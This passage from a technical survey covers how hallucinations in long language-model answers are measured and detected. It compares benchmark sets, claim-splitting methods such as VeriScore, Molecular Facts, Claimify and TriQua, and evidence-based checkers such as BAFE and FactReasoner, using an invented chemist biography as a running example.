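The distances also depend on how well a language model extracts the facts. If it treats "Voss" and "Mara Voss" as two people, it lengthens some paths and breaks others. Li and colleagues' detector, HRKG-HD, works on the same kind of graph, so their measure of difficulty is not independent of the method they recommend.

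The 60% figure therefore describes text designed to be full of links, and is a poor guide to how often errors in ordinary articles have distant dependencies. The 24% in Long-PHD is a better guide, though it comes from an old model and has the same problem with graph distance. LHD remains the best of these sets for testing whether a detector fails when facts are densely connected. A developer who uses it should also report results on an ordinary set.

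### Error rates of recent models

The public prompts have become easy for strong models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests on LongFact and FActScore graded by o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser. Each batch came with the original question and the full answer, so o3 could see what a pronoun referred to. The table shows the share of claims o3 judged false, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

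| Model | Web browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Without browsing, the older GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors on LongFact than GPT-5. Such small differences don't establish which model is more reliable. An error rate ignores how much a model said, so a cautious answer with few details can score better than a fuller one. Graders also make mistakes. In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on only 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did.

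Those conversations were also harder than the public prompts. With browsing, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims in them were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The answers were much shorter than the articles in LHD, averaging about eight claims.

Other companies' results are hard to compare with these. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on the FActScore biographies with web search but without reasoning. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* gives its score as 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions. These are error rates, so lower is better, whereas in the original method a higher FActScore is better. For later models, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses an internal test of single answers instead. Grok 4.6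 made unsupported or invented claims at a rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider can't tell whether Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 because of harder questions, longer answers or the model itself. Few developers publish LongFact results. LLM Stats lists a score on the object prompts only for GPT-5.

The lower the error rate, the more work it takes to build a test set. If 1% of claims are false, a developer who wants 200 false claims needs about 20,000 claims checked. For a test of research questions, two postgraduates took around ten hours to check some 120 claims. At that pace, checking 20,000 would take more than 1,600 hours.

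That test was part of *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which made the questions harder instead. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three answers. Outside programming, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then finds the source, reads its full text where possible and decides whether it supports the claim.

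Among models from late 2025, the average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Web search reduced these to 30.2% and 38.2%. These rates are much higher than the 1% on LongFact, but the two tests measure different things. In HalluHard, a claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it, even if the claim is true. This is closer to a measure of faithfulness to a source document, except that the model chooses the document.

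Most failures were of the second type, where the cited source did not support the content. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong or missing source for 7.0% of claims, while 29.5% had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. Missing web access has a similar effect. GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it was offline, according to *Nature*'s account, which appears in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

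The judge agreed with people on 97.0% of verdicts about whether a source was right and 87.9% of verdicts about its content. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge's agreement with people is high enough to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 60%, but would be too low to rank models whose error rates are around 1%.

HalluHard can also test dependence between answers. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the domains with citations, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. The repeated references are fairly direct evidence that errors carry forward, but the overall rise is weaker evidence because follow-up questions may be harder. The rate fell in programming, where the follow-ups tended to narrow the task.

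The set is less informative within a single answer. The judge checks a random sample of five claims, which may include a false conclusion but not the error that led to it. For programming answers, however, Fan and colleagues had the judge read the whole answer, because a function call can look invented when the model has defined that function a few lines earlier.

### Choosing a set

These sets alone can't test whether a detector can trace a derived error to its origin. To test that, a developer has to label the links or plant an error whose consequences are known in advance, much as Zhao and colleagues did when they falsified the first sentence of a biography. Zheng and colleagues' shuffled summaries similarly help test detection of false causal links, though they test agreement with a source text.

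| Purpose | Set | Labels | Base rate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how false sentences cluster | WikiBio-GPT3 | Human, by sentence | 95% of passages | Old model; almost no clean passages |
| Judging short articles as a whole | PHD | Human, by passage | 26% of passages | Little room for distant links |
| Comparing claim verdicts with people's | FActScore's labelled biographies | Human, by claim | 42% of ChatGPT's claims | Misses errors that lie between claims |
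| Rating a new model's long answers | LongFact | None; needs a grader | About 1% of GPT-5's claims | Too easy to separate strong models |
| Locating faults in answers to questions | HaluQuestQA | Human, by stretch of text | Depends on which faults count | Some marked faults are not factual errors |
| Stress-testing on densely linked facts | LHD | Human, by sentence and passage | Probably 91% of passages | The prompt creates the links |
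| Testing cited answers over several turns | HalluHard | Automatic, by claim; by answer for code | 30% to 85%, depending on the model | Measures support from the cited source |

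## Splitting a passage into claims without losing what links them

Most factuality checkers first split the passage into claims. They then look for evidence on each claim, give it a verdict and combine the verdicts into a score. Because the later steps work only from the claims, they can't find an error that no claim contains.

Splitting can hide the link error in the Voss biography. If a splitter turns the third sentence into "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962" and "Mara Voss synthesised corvanol", both claims are true, and the false "for" that joined them is gone. The passage now has eight claims, five of them true, so its factual precision rises from 56% to 62.5%. If it had no other errors, it would score 100%.

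Since 2023 researchers have proposed a series of repairs. Most of them fix unclear references, and only a few preserve the links between facts.

### Atomic facts and rewritten claims

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) set the pattern by using GPT-3.5 to break biographies into short claims, called atomic facts. Splitting text this way doesn't always lose links. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) splits a sentence saying that the actor Liam Neeson "first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his starring role" in *Schindler's List*. One of the six resulting claims is that he gained recognition for his starring role, which preserves that connection, but none of the six keeps the word "first". If Neeson had already become known a decade earlier, all six claims could pass even though the sentence was false. What is preserved depends on how the model writes the claims, and the final score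 doesn't show what was lost.

FActScore's atomic facts also keep their pronouns. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. This does limited harm in a biography, because FActScore's prompt names the subject for the checker. It does more harm when the unclear words refer to something else. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, the claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed, but it failed when rewritten to name the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

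SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) adds a step in which a model rewrites each atomic fact as a self-contained claim, using the full answer to replace vague references with names. Another step removes claims that are irrelevant to the question.

Song and colleagues found several faults in SAFE. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the relevance step removed some claims that were worth checking. SAFE also split text too finely. From one passage, it produced separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, the last three claims would all be false, and one mistake would count three times.

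Rewriting can't recover a lost link either. It replaces "she" with a name, but nothing prompts it to restore the "for" that linked the prize to corvanol.

### Keeping modifiers and nearby sentences

VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, uses larger claims. Each one describes a single event or state, with whatever modifiers a reader needs to identify it, such as a time or a place. The model extracts claims from one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can write self-contained claims without a separate rewriting step. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, which a checker can't verify.

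Under these rules, the third sentence of the Voss biography could stay whole, as "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962 for her synthesis of corvanol". That claim is false, so the checker could catch the link error. But a model following the rules could reasonably leave out the reason for the prize, because the year is enough to identify the event.

Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, or 93%. They judged which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so their preference is weak evidence of how well either method preserves the links between claims. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked.

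The narrow window is a weakness in long texts. Three earlier sentences are enough for the Voss biography, but in a long article "the prize" might refer to something mentioned forty sentences earlier. For paragraphs of more than five sentences, VeriScore also supplies the paragraph's first sentence, but this helps only if that sentence contains the name.

### People who share a name

Even a full name may not identify a person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A page about a different Ann Jansson could support it, so the claim has to specify the Swedish footballer. Adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim too specific, because few documents mention all these details and a mistake in any of them would make the whole claim fail.

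They therefore set two requirements. A claim must mean the same on its own as it did in the passage, and the rewrite must add as little as possible. For the second requirement, let *M* be the set of rewrites that meet the first, and let *E*(*m*) be the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*. The best rewrite is the one with the most supporting documents:

*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)|, over all *m* in *M*

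For example, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents will confirm it. The formula is an ideal, since nobody counts the documents in practice. It also doesn't help with a false claim, because no document supports the claim under any wording.

The working method has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject of the claim and uses its own knowledge to judge whether other people share the name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year. In the second, it adds that detail from the passage to the claim. If the model had no information about a painter called Mara Voss, it would not add "the chemist" to a claim about a chemist with the same name.

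Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share names. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Type of claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
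| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The simple prompt had the best overall accuracy, and molecular facts were best at catching unsupported claims, though by a small margin. The percentages imply that about 116 of the claims were unsupported, of which molecular facts caught about 45 and the simple prompt about 39, so even the best method missed most of them.

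The main argument for molecular facts is that they avoid needless detail. In a manual check of 25 claims, 52% of molecular facts were clear without needless detail, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple prompt. In a separate experiment on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, needless additions made a supported claim fail in 1.7% of cases with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At those rates, a biography with 40 claims would get roughly one to four wrong verdicts.

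Chiang and Lee, who reported the merged biography of two men called Dick Hanley, kept the claims short but changed how the checker matches them to evidence. Their score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. The swimmer's page doesn't support the American football figure's date of death, so the merged biography no longer scores 100%.

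Annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies that models had written from Wikipedia passages:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse at keeping people who share a name apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore gave Llama 86.4%, capturing only about half the drop that human evaluators found. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the figures don't show how often current models confuse namesakes. But any method that checks each claim against all available pages still has the same scoring weakness.

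D-FActScore would catch the claim about Oslo if it were true only of the painter. It would still miss the link error, because the chemist's page supports both the prize and the synthesis. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this gap with a nonsensical example, in which Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The score counts both facts as supported but doesn't check whether one explains the other.

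### Checking a claim beside its context

When a rewrite adds details to a claim, it is unclear which part the verdict should cover. The DnDScore method of Wanner and colleagues gives the checker both the short claim and its rewritten form, but asks for a verdict only on the short one. In one example, the short claim is that a man began his wrestling career. The rewrite correctly names him as Fuerza Guerrera but adds an alias that belongs to another wrestler. A checker that judges the rewrite alone rejects it because of the alias, while DnDScore correctly accepts the short claim.

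Adding this context changed 17% of verdicts, almost always from false to true. On the same set of biographies written by 12 models, the average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the researchers split, rewrote and checked the claims. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which splitter was used. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the scores with human verdicts, so the higher scores may not be more accurate.

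If the verdict covers only the short claim, errors in the context also go uncounted unless another claim states them. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite clarifies that Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family by calling him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, when he is actually Carl Philip's brother-in-law. The short claim is true, but somebody still has to check the relationship. Similarly, "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize" would pass even if the context beside it gave the wrong reason.

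### Sentences with more than one meaning

Rewriting a sentence assumes that the surrounding text makes its meaning clear. Claimify, the method Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, does not make this assumption. It selects the verifiable content in each sentence, then looks for ambiguity before splitting the sentence into claims.

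The sentence "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and ...", an example from the Claimify paper, could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, the second reading is the natural one. If readers would be unlikely to agree on a reading, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It usually puts inferred details in square brackets so a checker can tell them from the original wording.

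Dropping a sentence is safer than guessing, but any false statement in it goes unchecked. A checker that uses Claimify should report how many sentences it dropped, because a high score based on half the passage is weak evidence that the whole passage is accurate.

Metropolitansky and Larson also devised a test for missing context, which may be more useful than Claimify itself for handling links between claims. For each claim *C*, a model writes a version *C*max that includes as much of the passage's context as possible. The tester gathers evidence for each version separately and compares the verdicts. Missing context is a problem if it changes the verdict. For instance, "John Smith supports government regulations" could mislead if Smith was discussing only electric vehicles, because he may oppose regulation elsewhere.

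In the Voss biography, *C* could be "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962", and *C*max could add "for her synthesis of corvanol". The first is true and the second is false, so comparing them reveals the lost link. The test was designed to grade splitters, but a checker could also run it on sentences that contain words such as "for", "because" or "after". The test requires a second search and verdict for each claim, and it works only if the model includes the relation in *C*max.

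The tester should compare the evidence as well as the verdicts. The original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy, but a page about a building designer called John Miller could support the extracted claim that "Miller has been described as an architect". Both the sentence and the claim would pass, even though the evidence for the claim is about a different man.

### Giving each part of a claim its own verdict

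TriQua, which Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, introduced in August 2026, keeps a claim together but scores its parts separately. It stores a simple fact as a knowledge triple. For a more complex fact it attaches qualifiers, which are labelled details such as a time, place or cause. The third sentence of the Voss biography would become:

- base triple: (Mara Voss, won, Lenk Prize)
- time: 1962
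- reason: synthesis of corvanol

The checker receives all three parts together and marks the ones that are wrong. Here it should accept the triple and the year and reject the reason, so two of the three parts count as correct. VeriScore would reject the whole claim without showing which part is wrong, and plain triples might miss the error. Of the methods described here, TriQua comes closest to both keeping a link and locating the error in it.

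TriQua handles chains of links less well, because a qualifier can modify only the base triple. Suppose the sentence said that Voss won the prize for a synthesis she completed in 1958. The date belongs to the synthesis and needs its own triple. Attaching it to the prize would create a false claim that the passage never made. Two language models judged that 1% to 2% of TriQua's facts misused qualifiers, and this particular mistake was more common in complex answers than in biographies.

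Liu and colleagues also compared automatic scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies, running each method with five models. TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua's advantage is consistent but small. Because the human scores come from FActScore's atomic facts, which can themselves omit links, matching those scores more closely is not evidence that TriQua catches more link errors.

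*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) addresses links more directly by having a model list the relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time and comparison, before it splits a sentence. With the trained model doing the splitting, the final verdicts scored an average of 71.8 across six tests, compared with 69.8 using VeriScore's prompt on the same base model. The untrained version, which also listed the relations, scored about 69.2. So listing relations did not improve ordinary verdicts by itself, but it might still help with link errors, which these tests didn't isolate.

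### Small claims and large claims

Splitting a passage into small claims makes errors easier to locate and verdicts easier to agree on. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the same text. The models agreed more on claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.84) than on sentences (0.63 to 0.70), likely because a sentence can be partly true and partly false.

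Splitting has no natural stopping point, however. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be divided until one of the pieces was "California exists". Very small claims can also be useless to a detector that turns each claim into a question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A question about her profession has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, and a question about whether she was an actor gives the answer away. The original sentence produces a better question because it lists all her professions.

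Large claims keep more context, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, the average number of claims per text ranged from 1.7 to 22.9 depending on the splitter, and their own splitter averaged 8.1.

Sometimes it is better not to split at all. On a collection of short claims with evidence supplied, Liu and colleagues found that a large Qwen3.5 model scored 86.2 when it checked each claim whole, compared with 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller model, checking whole claims beat TriQua by about four points. When a checker splits a claim, one mistaken verdict on a part is enough to reject the whole. This test favoured whole claims because no search was necessary, and checking a long biography is a different task, but the result is still a good reason to keep the original sentences.

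A practical compromise is to check both the small claims and the sentence they came from. If every claim passes but the sentence fails, the error probably lies in a link or in a word that the splitter dropped. The checker should also store the position of each claim. The rewritten claims don't record that Voss's age depends on her birth year, so a checker that has only those claims can't trace a wrong age back to a wrong birth year.

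### What tests of splitters measure

Recent splitters do well on the usual tests. In a study by Bouchard and colleagues, two authors examined 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They judged 409 claims (99.8%) faithful to the answer and 397 (96.8%) understandable on their own, and found three claims missing.

The split that hid the error about the Lenk Prize could do equally well. "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962" and "Mara Voss synthesised corvanol" are both faithful to the passage and make sense alone. The loss of the reason for the prize would show up only in the count of missing claims, and only if the reviewers treated that reason as a separate claim. A better test would score links separately, by listing the causes, comparisons and time relations in each sentence and counting how many remain in the claims.

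These percentages also make splitting look more stable than it is. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Some of the lists may differ only in wording. In a separate check of 300 extracted claims, two people working independently both judged that 24 were not claims.

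True but irrelevant claims can raise a score too. When Amatya and colleagues filtered them out, the precision of models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual requests. The real effect is probably smaller, because people agreed with the filter on only 55% of the claims it removed.

### A checklist of splitting faults

| Fault | How it shows | Example |
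|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Every claim passes, but the original sentence fails | The prize and corvanol, without "for" |
| Lost modifier | The verdict changes when a date, place or word such as "first" goes back in | Neeson's recognition in the mid-1990s |
| Unclear reference | The claim contains "she", "there" or "the prize" with nothing to explain it | "She wrote for the school's newspaper" |
| Mixed identities | Claims about one person draw support from pages about several | The two men called Dick Hanley |
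| Needless or wrong addition | The claim fails, but passes without a detail that the rewrite added | Fuerza Guerrera's alias |
| Misattached detail | A date or place belongs to a different event in the original sentence | The year of the synthesis, attached to the prize |
| Splitting too finely | Several claims repeat one fact, and removing the repeats changes the score | Longwood House |
| Splitting too little | A claim fails, and any of several parts could be the cause | The third sentence of the Voss biography, kept whole |
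| Missing content | A factual sentence produces no claims | An ambiguous sentence that Claimify drops |
| Lost dependency | Two related errors appear as separate mistakes | Voss's birth year and her age in 1962 |
| Unstable splitting | A second run on the same passage gives different claims | VeriScore's repeated runs |

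## Checking claims against outside evidence, one by one and together

The simplest way to check a list of claims against outside evidence is to check each one separately. The checker searches for relevant text, compares it with the claim and labels the claim supported or unsupported. For the Voss biography, this means nine searches and nine labels, and the label for her birth year doesn't affect the label for her age.

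Some newer methods put the claims and the evidence into one probabilistic model, so they can judge each claim against all the evidence the search found. One of them, FactReasoner, did clearly better than checking each claim separately when its only evidence was Wikipedia, and about equally well with web search. But it doesn't link the passage's claims to one another, so it would still miss the connection between Voss's birth year and her age.

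### How a single claim gets its verdict

The automatic checker that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built for *FActScore* retrieves several Wikipedia passages and gives them to a language model, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?" The checker then compares the probabilities of the two answers. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without passages, it estimated their factual precision at 90.1%, far above the human annotators' 58.3%. With passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%.

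The error rate below 2% that the paper reports for its best checkers is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. Labelling claims at random gives an error rate of 8.3 points on ChatGPT's biographies, lower than the 17.1 points of a small LLaMA model with retrieval. ChatGPT was also better at judging individual claims than the LLaMA-based checker that came closest to the overall human score. Errors that cancel are tolerable for ranking models, but correcting a passage requires knowing which claims are wrong.

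The human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", which they gave to some claims that depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Min and colleagues found that other kinds of irrelevant claim were rare in text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which suggests that roughly 14% of InstructGPT's claims and 10% of ChatGPT's built on an earlier error. These claims lower the score just as unsupported ones do. The automatic checker has only two labels, so it can't distinguish errors that build on earlier ones from other errors.

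### One page, many searches, or one page and then one search

FActScore rejects true claims that the subject's Wikipedia page doesn't mention, even when another page confirms them. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contained the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects this claim because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's page confirms it.

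SAFE searches Google instead. For each claim, it writes a query and reads the results, repeating this five times by default before it gives a verdict. Bang and colleagues describe the original version as running on GPT-3.5 and Serper, a commercial search service. Zhao and colleagues' checker, BAFE, combines the two approaches. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and runs a single Google search.

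Zhao and colleagues compared all three on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full access to the web labelled each claim, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | Repeated Google searches | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
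| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one search | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |

FActScore disagreed with the human annotators on 236 claims, SAFE on 122 and BAFE on 84. FActScore did worse partly because it defines a supported claim relative to a chosen source, here Wikipedia, whereas the annotators could use any site. The result is still the relevant one for a reader who wants to know whether a biography is true.

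More surprisingly, SAFE lost to a method that ran a fifth as many searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated queries often returned the same results, and that extra snippets could distract the model that gave the verdict. A snippet also carries less context than a full page. The times are for a checker that handles claims one after another, so running the searches in parallel would shorten SAFE's 29 minutes but not reduce the cost.

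BAFE's second step can turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse. If the first step wrongly approves a claim because the page describes a namesake, nothing later corrects the mistake. A checker that must catch as many errors as possible should send some approved claims to the second step too.

How much the choice of source matters depends on the subject. In preliminary tests for *FactAlign* (2024), replacing SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia retrieval changed little on prompts about well-known objects. The number of supported claims correlated with SAFE's count at 0.93, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. Any effect of missing Wikipedia pages would appear in the lower correlation.

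A missing page is also the most common reason to distrust an "unsupported" label. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity, a search-based system, that annotators had rejected. In seven cases, the annotators rejected a claim because Wikipedia didn't mention it and should have if it were true. One was the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. Such an omission is reasonable evidence when the film is famous, but it would be poor evidence about a minor chemist such as Voss, whose page, if she had one, might be three sentences long.

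### Extracting and checking in one pass

Checking claims separately is slow because each one needs its own search and verdict. For a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge them. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the extraction and judging calls with one call to an 8-billion-parameter model. The system uses each sentence of the response as a search query and pools the results, which total about 4,000 tokens. The model then reads the response and the pooled evidence together and lists the claims with a label for each.

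VeriFastScore's reported speedup over VeriScore is 6.6 times overall, and 9.9 times excluding search time. The reported average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a ratio of about 4.5, so the 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for individual responses.

VeriFastScore's accuracy figures measure its agreement with VeriScore, which also supplied its training labels. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.80 across individual responses and 0.94 across 12 models. GPT-4o, given the same task and three examples, reached only 0.33 across responses, so the training made a real difference. The methods agreed less closely on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 17.6% a different label and missed 15%. This is close enough to rank models, but too loose to mark errors in a particular text unless a slower checker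 reviews the results.

Reading the whole response at once can help a checker handle sentences that depend on one another, but it can also introduce errors. From a passage on the hazards of crossing a rainforest, VeriScore extracted the absurd claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, while VeriFastScore correctly attributed the rainstorms to unpredictable weather. But VeriFastScore sometimes joined unrelated clauses into a causal claim that the response never made, then rejected that claim.

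Dependence between sentences also makes searching harder. "She studied chemistry at the university there" is useless as a search query because it doesn't identify the person or the place. Only 17% of the web addresses retrieved with VeriScore's self-contained claims also appeared in the sentence searches, although about 60% of claims had at least one address in common. Pooling the search results partly compensates, because a search on the sentence that names Voss can supply evidence for the sentence that doesn't.

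### Two claims that are true or false together

Even when a checker pools evidence, no rule connects its verdicts on different claims. For example, suppose that separate checks give "Mara Voss was born in 1931" a probability of 0.2 and "Mara Voss was aged 31 in 1962" a probability of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker rejects the first claim and accepts the second.

Leaving aside the exact date of her birthday, the claims must both be true or both be false. If the two probabilities rest on separate evidence, the chance that both are true is proportional to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the chance that both are false is proportional to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The other two combinations are impossible, so each claim now has the probability

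0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37

The checker now rejects both. The strong evidence against the birth year has outweighed the weaker evidence for the age.

A less certain link has a weaker effect. If the checker weights each combination 0.9 when the claims agree and 0.1 when they disagree, the birth year comes out at 0.33 and the age at 0.45. The checker still rejects both, though it rejects the age only narrowly.

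The same arithmetic would turn a correct acceptance into a wrong rejection if the claims were linked by mistake, for example because the second was about another Mara Voss. It also lowers both probabilities without showing that the age came from the birth year, so it doesn't identify the original error.

### FactReasoner

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to claims and retrieved texts. A language model first splits the passage into claims and makes each one self-contained. The system then searches for texts relevant to each claim and builds a graphical model, which is a set of uncertain quantities with rules for how they affect one another.

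Every claim and every retrieved text becomes a variable that is either true or false. A claim starts with a probability of 0.5, since the method assumes nothing about the passage. A text from a reliable source starts at 0.99, and the user can set a lower figure for a less reliable one. A second model, the relation model, then reads pairs of items and decides whether one entails the other, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, with a probability *p* for that label. Each entailment or contradiction adds a factor, which is a table of weights for the four possible combinations:

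| Text | Claim | Weight if the text entails the claim | Weight if the text contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| True | False | 1 − *p* | *p* |
| False | True | *p* | *p* |
| False | False | *p* | *p* |

The last two rows are equal because a false text says nothing either way about the claim. The probability of any complete assignment *x* of true and false is the product of all the factors, divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

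*P*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ *f*ⱼ(*x*)

A claim's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the evidence, is the sum of *P*(*x*) over all assignments in which the claim is true. Computing this sum exactly is too slow for a long passage, so FactReasoner approximates it. A claim counts as supported if its posterior is above 0.5.

In the paper's example, one text entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The starting value of 0.5 cancels out. The weight for a true claim is

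(0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.800 × 0.108 = 0.0864

and the weight for a false claim is

(0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.206 × 0.900 = 0.1854

The posterior is 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854) = 0.32, so the claim is probably false. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third text that contradicts the second and has no bearing on the claim. This makes the second text less credible and raises the posterior to 0.59, so the claim is now probably true. A checker that looks only at how each text relates to the claim would ignore the third text.

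That change of verdict, however, is sensitive to the probability the relation model assigns to the contradiction. If the third text also has a prior of 0.99, a posterior of 0.59 requires that probability to be about 98.5%. At 90%, the posterior would be 0.41 and the claim would still count as false.

FactReasoner models links between evidence and claims and between pieces of evidence, but it has no factor that joins two claims. The claims "born in 1931" and "aged 31 in 1962" can therefore affect each other only through evidence related to both, and only by changing the model's estimate of how reliable that evidence is.

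Many dependencies involve more than two claims, so labeling pairs of claims, as the relation model does with pairs of texts, may not be enough to add the right factors between claims. A splitter would probably write the second claim as "Mara Voss was 31 when she won the Lenk Prize". Checking that claim requires both her birth year and the year of the prize, so a relation model that reads two claims at a time could reasonably find no link. The graph would need a factor over all three claims.

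### What the shared evidence added

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions of the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled against Wikipedia. The first version compares each claim only with the texts retrieved for it. The second compares it with every text retrieved for the passage, and the third also adds links between the texts. They compared these versions with the verdict prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and a similar checker called FactVerify, using the same claims, evidence and language model.

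The table gives results with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. F1 combines the share of the checker's approvals that are correct with the share of supported claims it approves, and a perfect score is 1. The score gap is the average difference between a biography's estimated factual precision and its precision according to human judgments.

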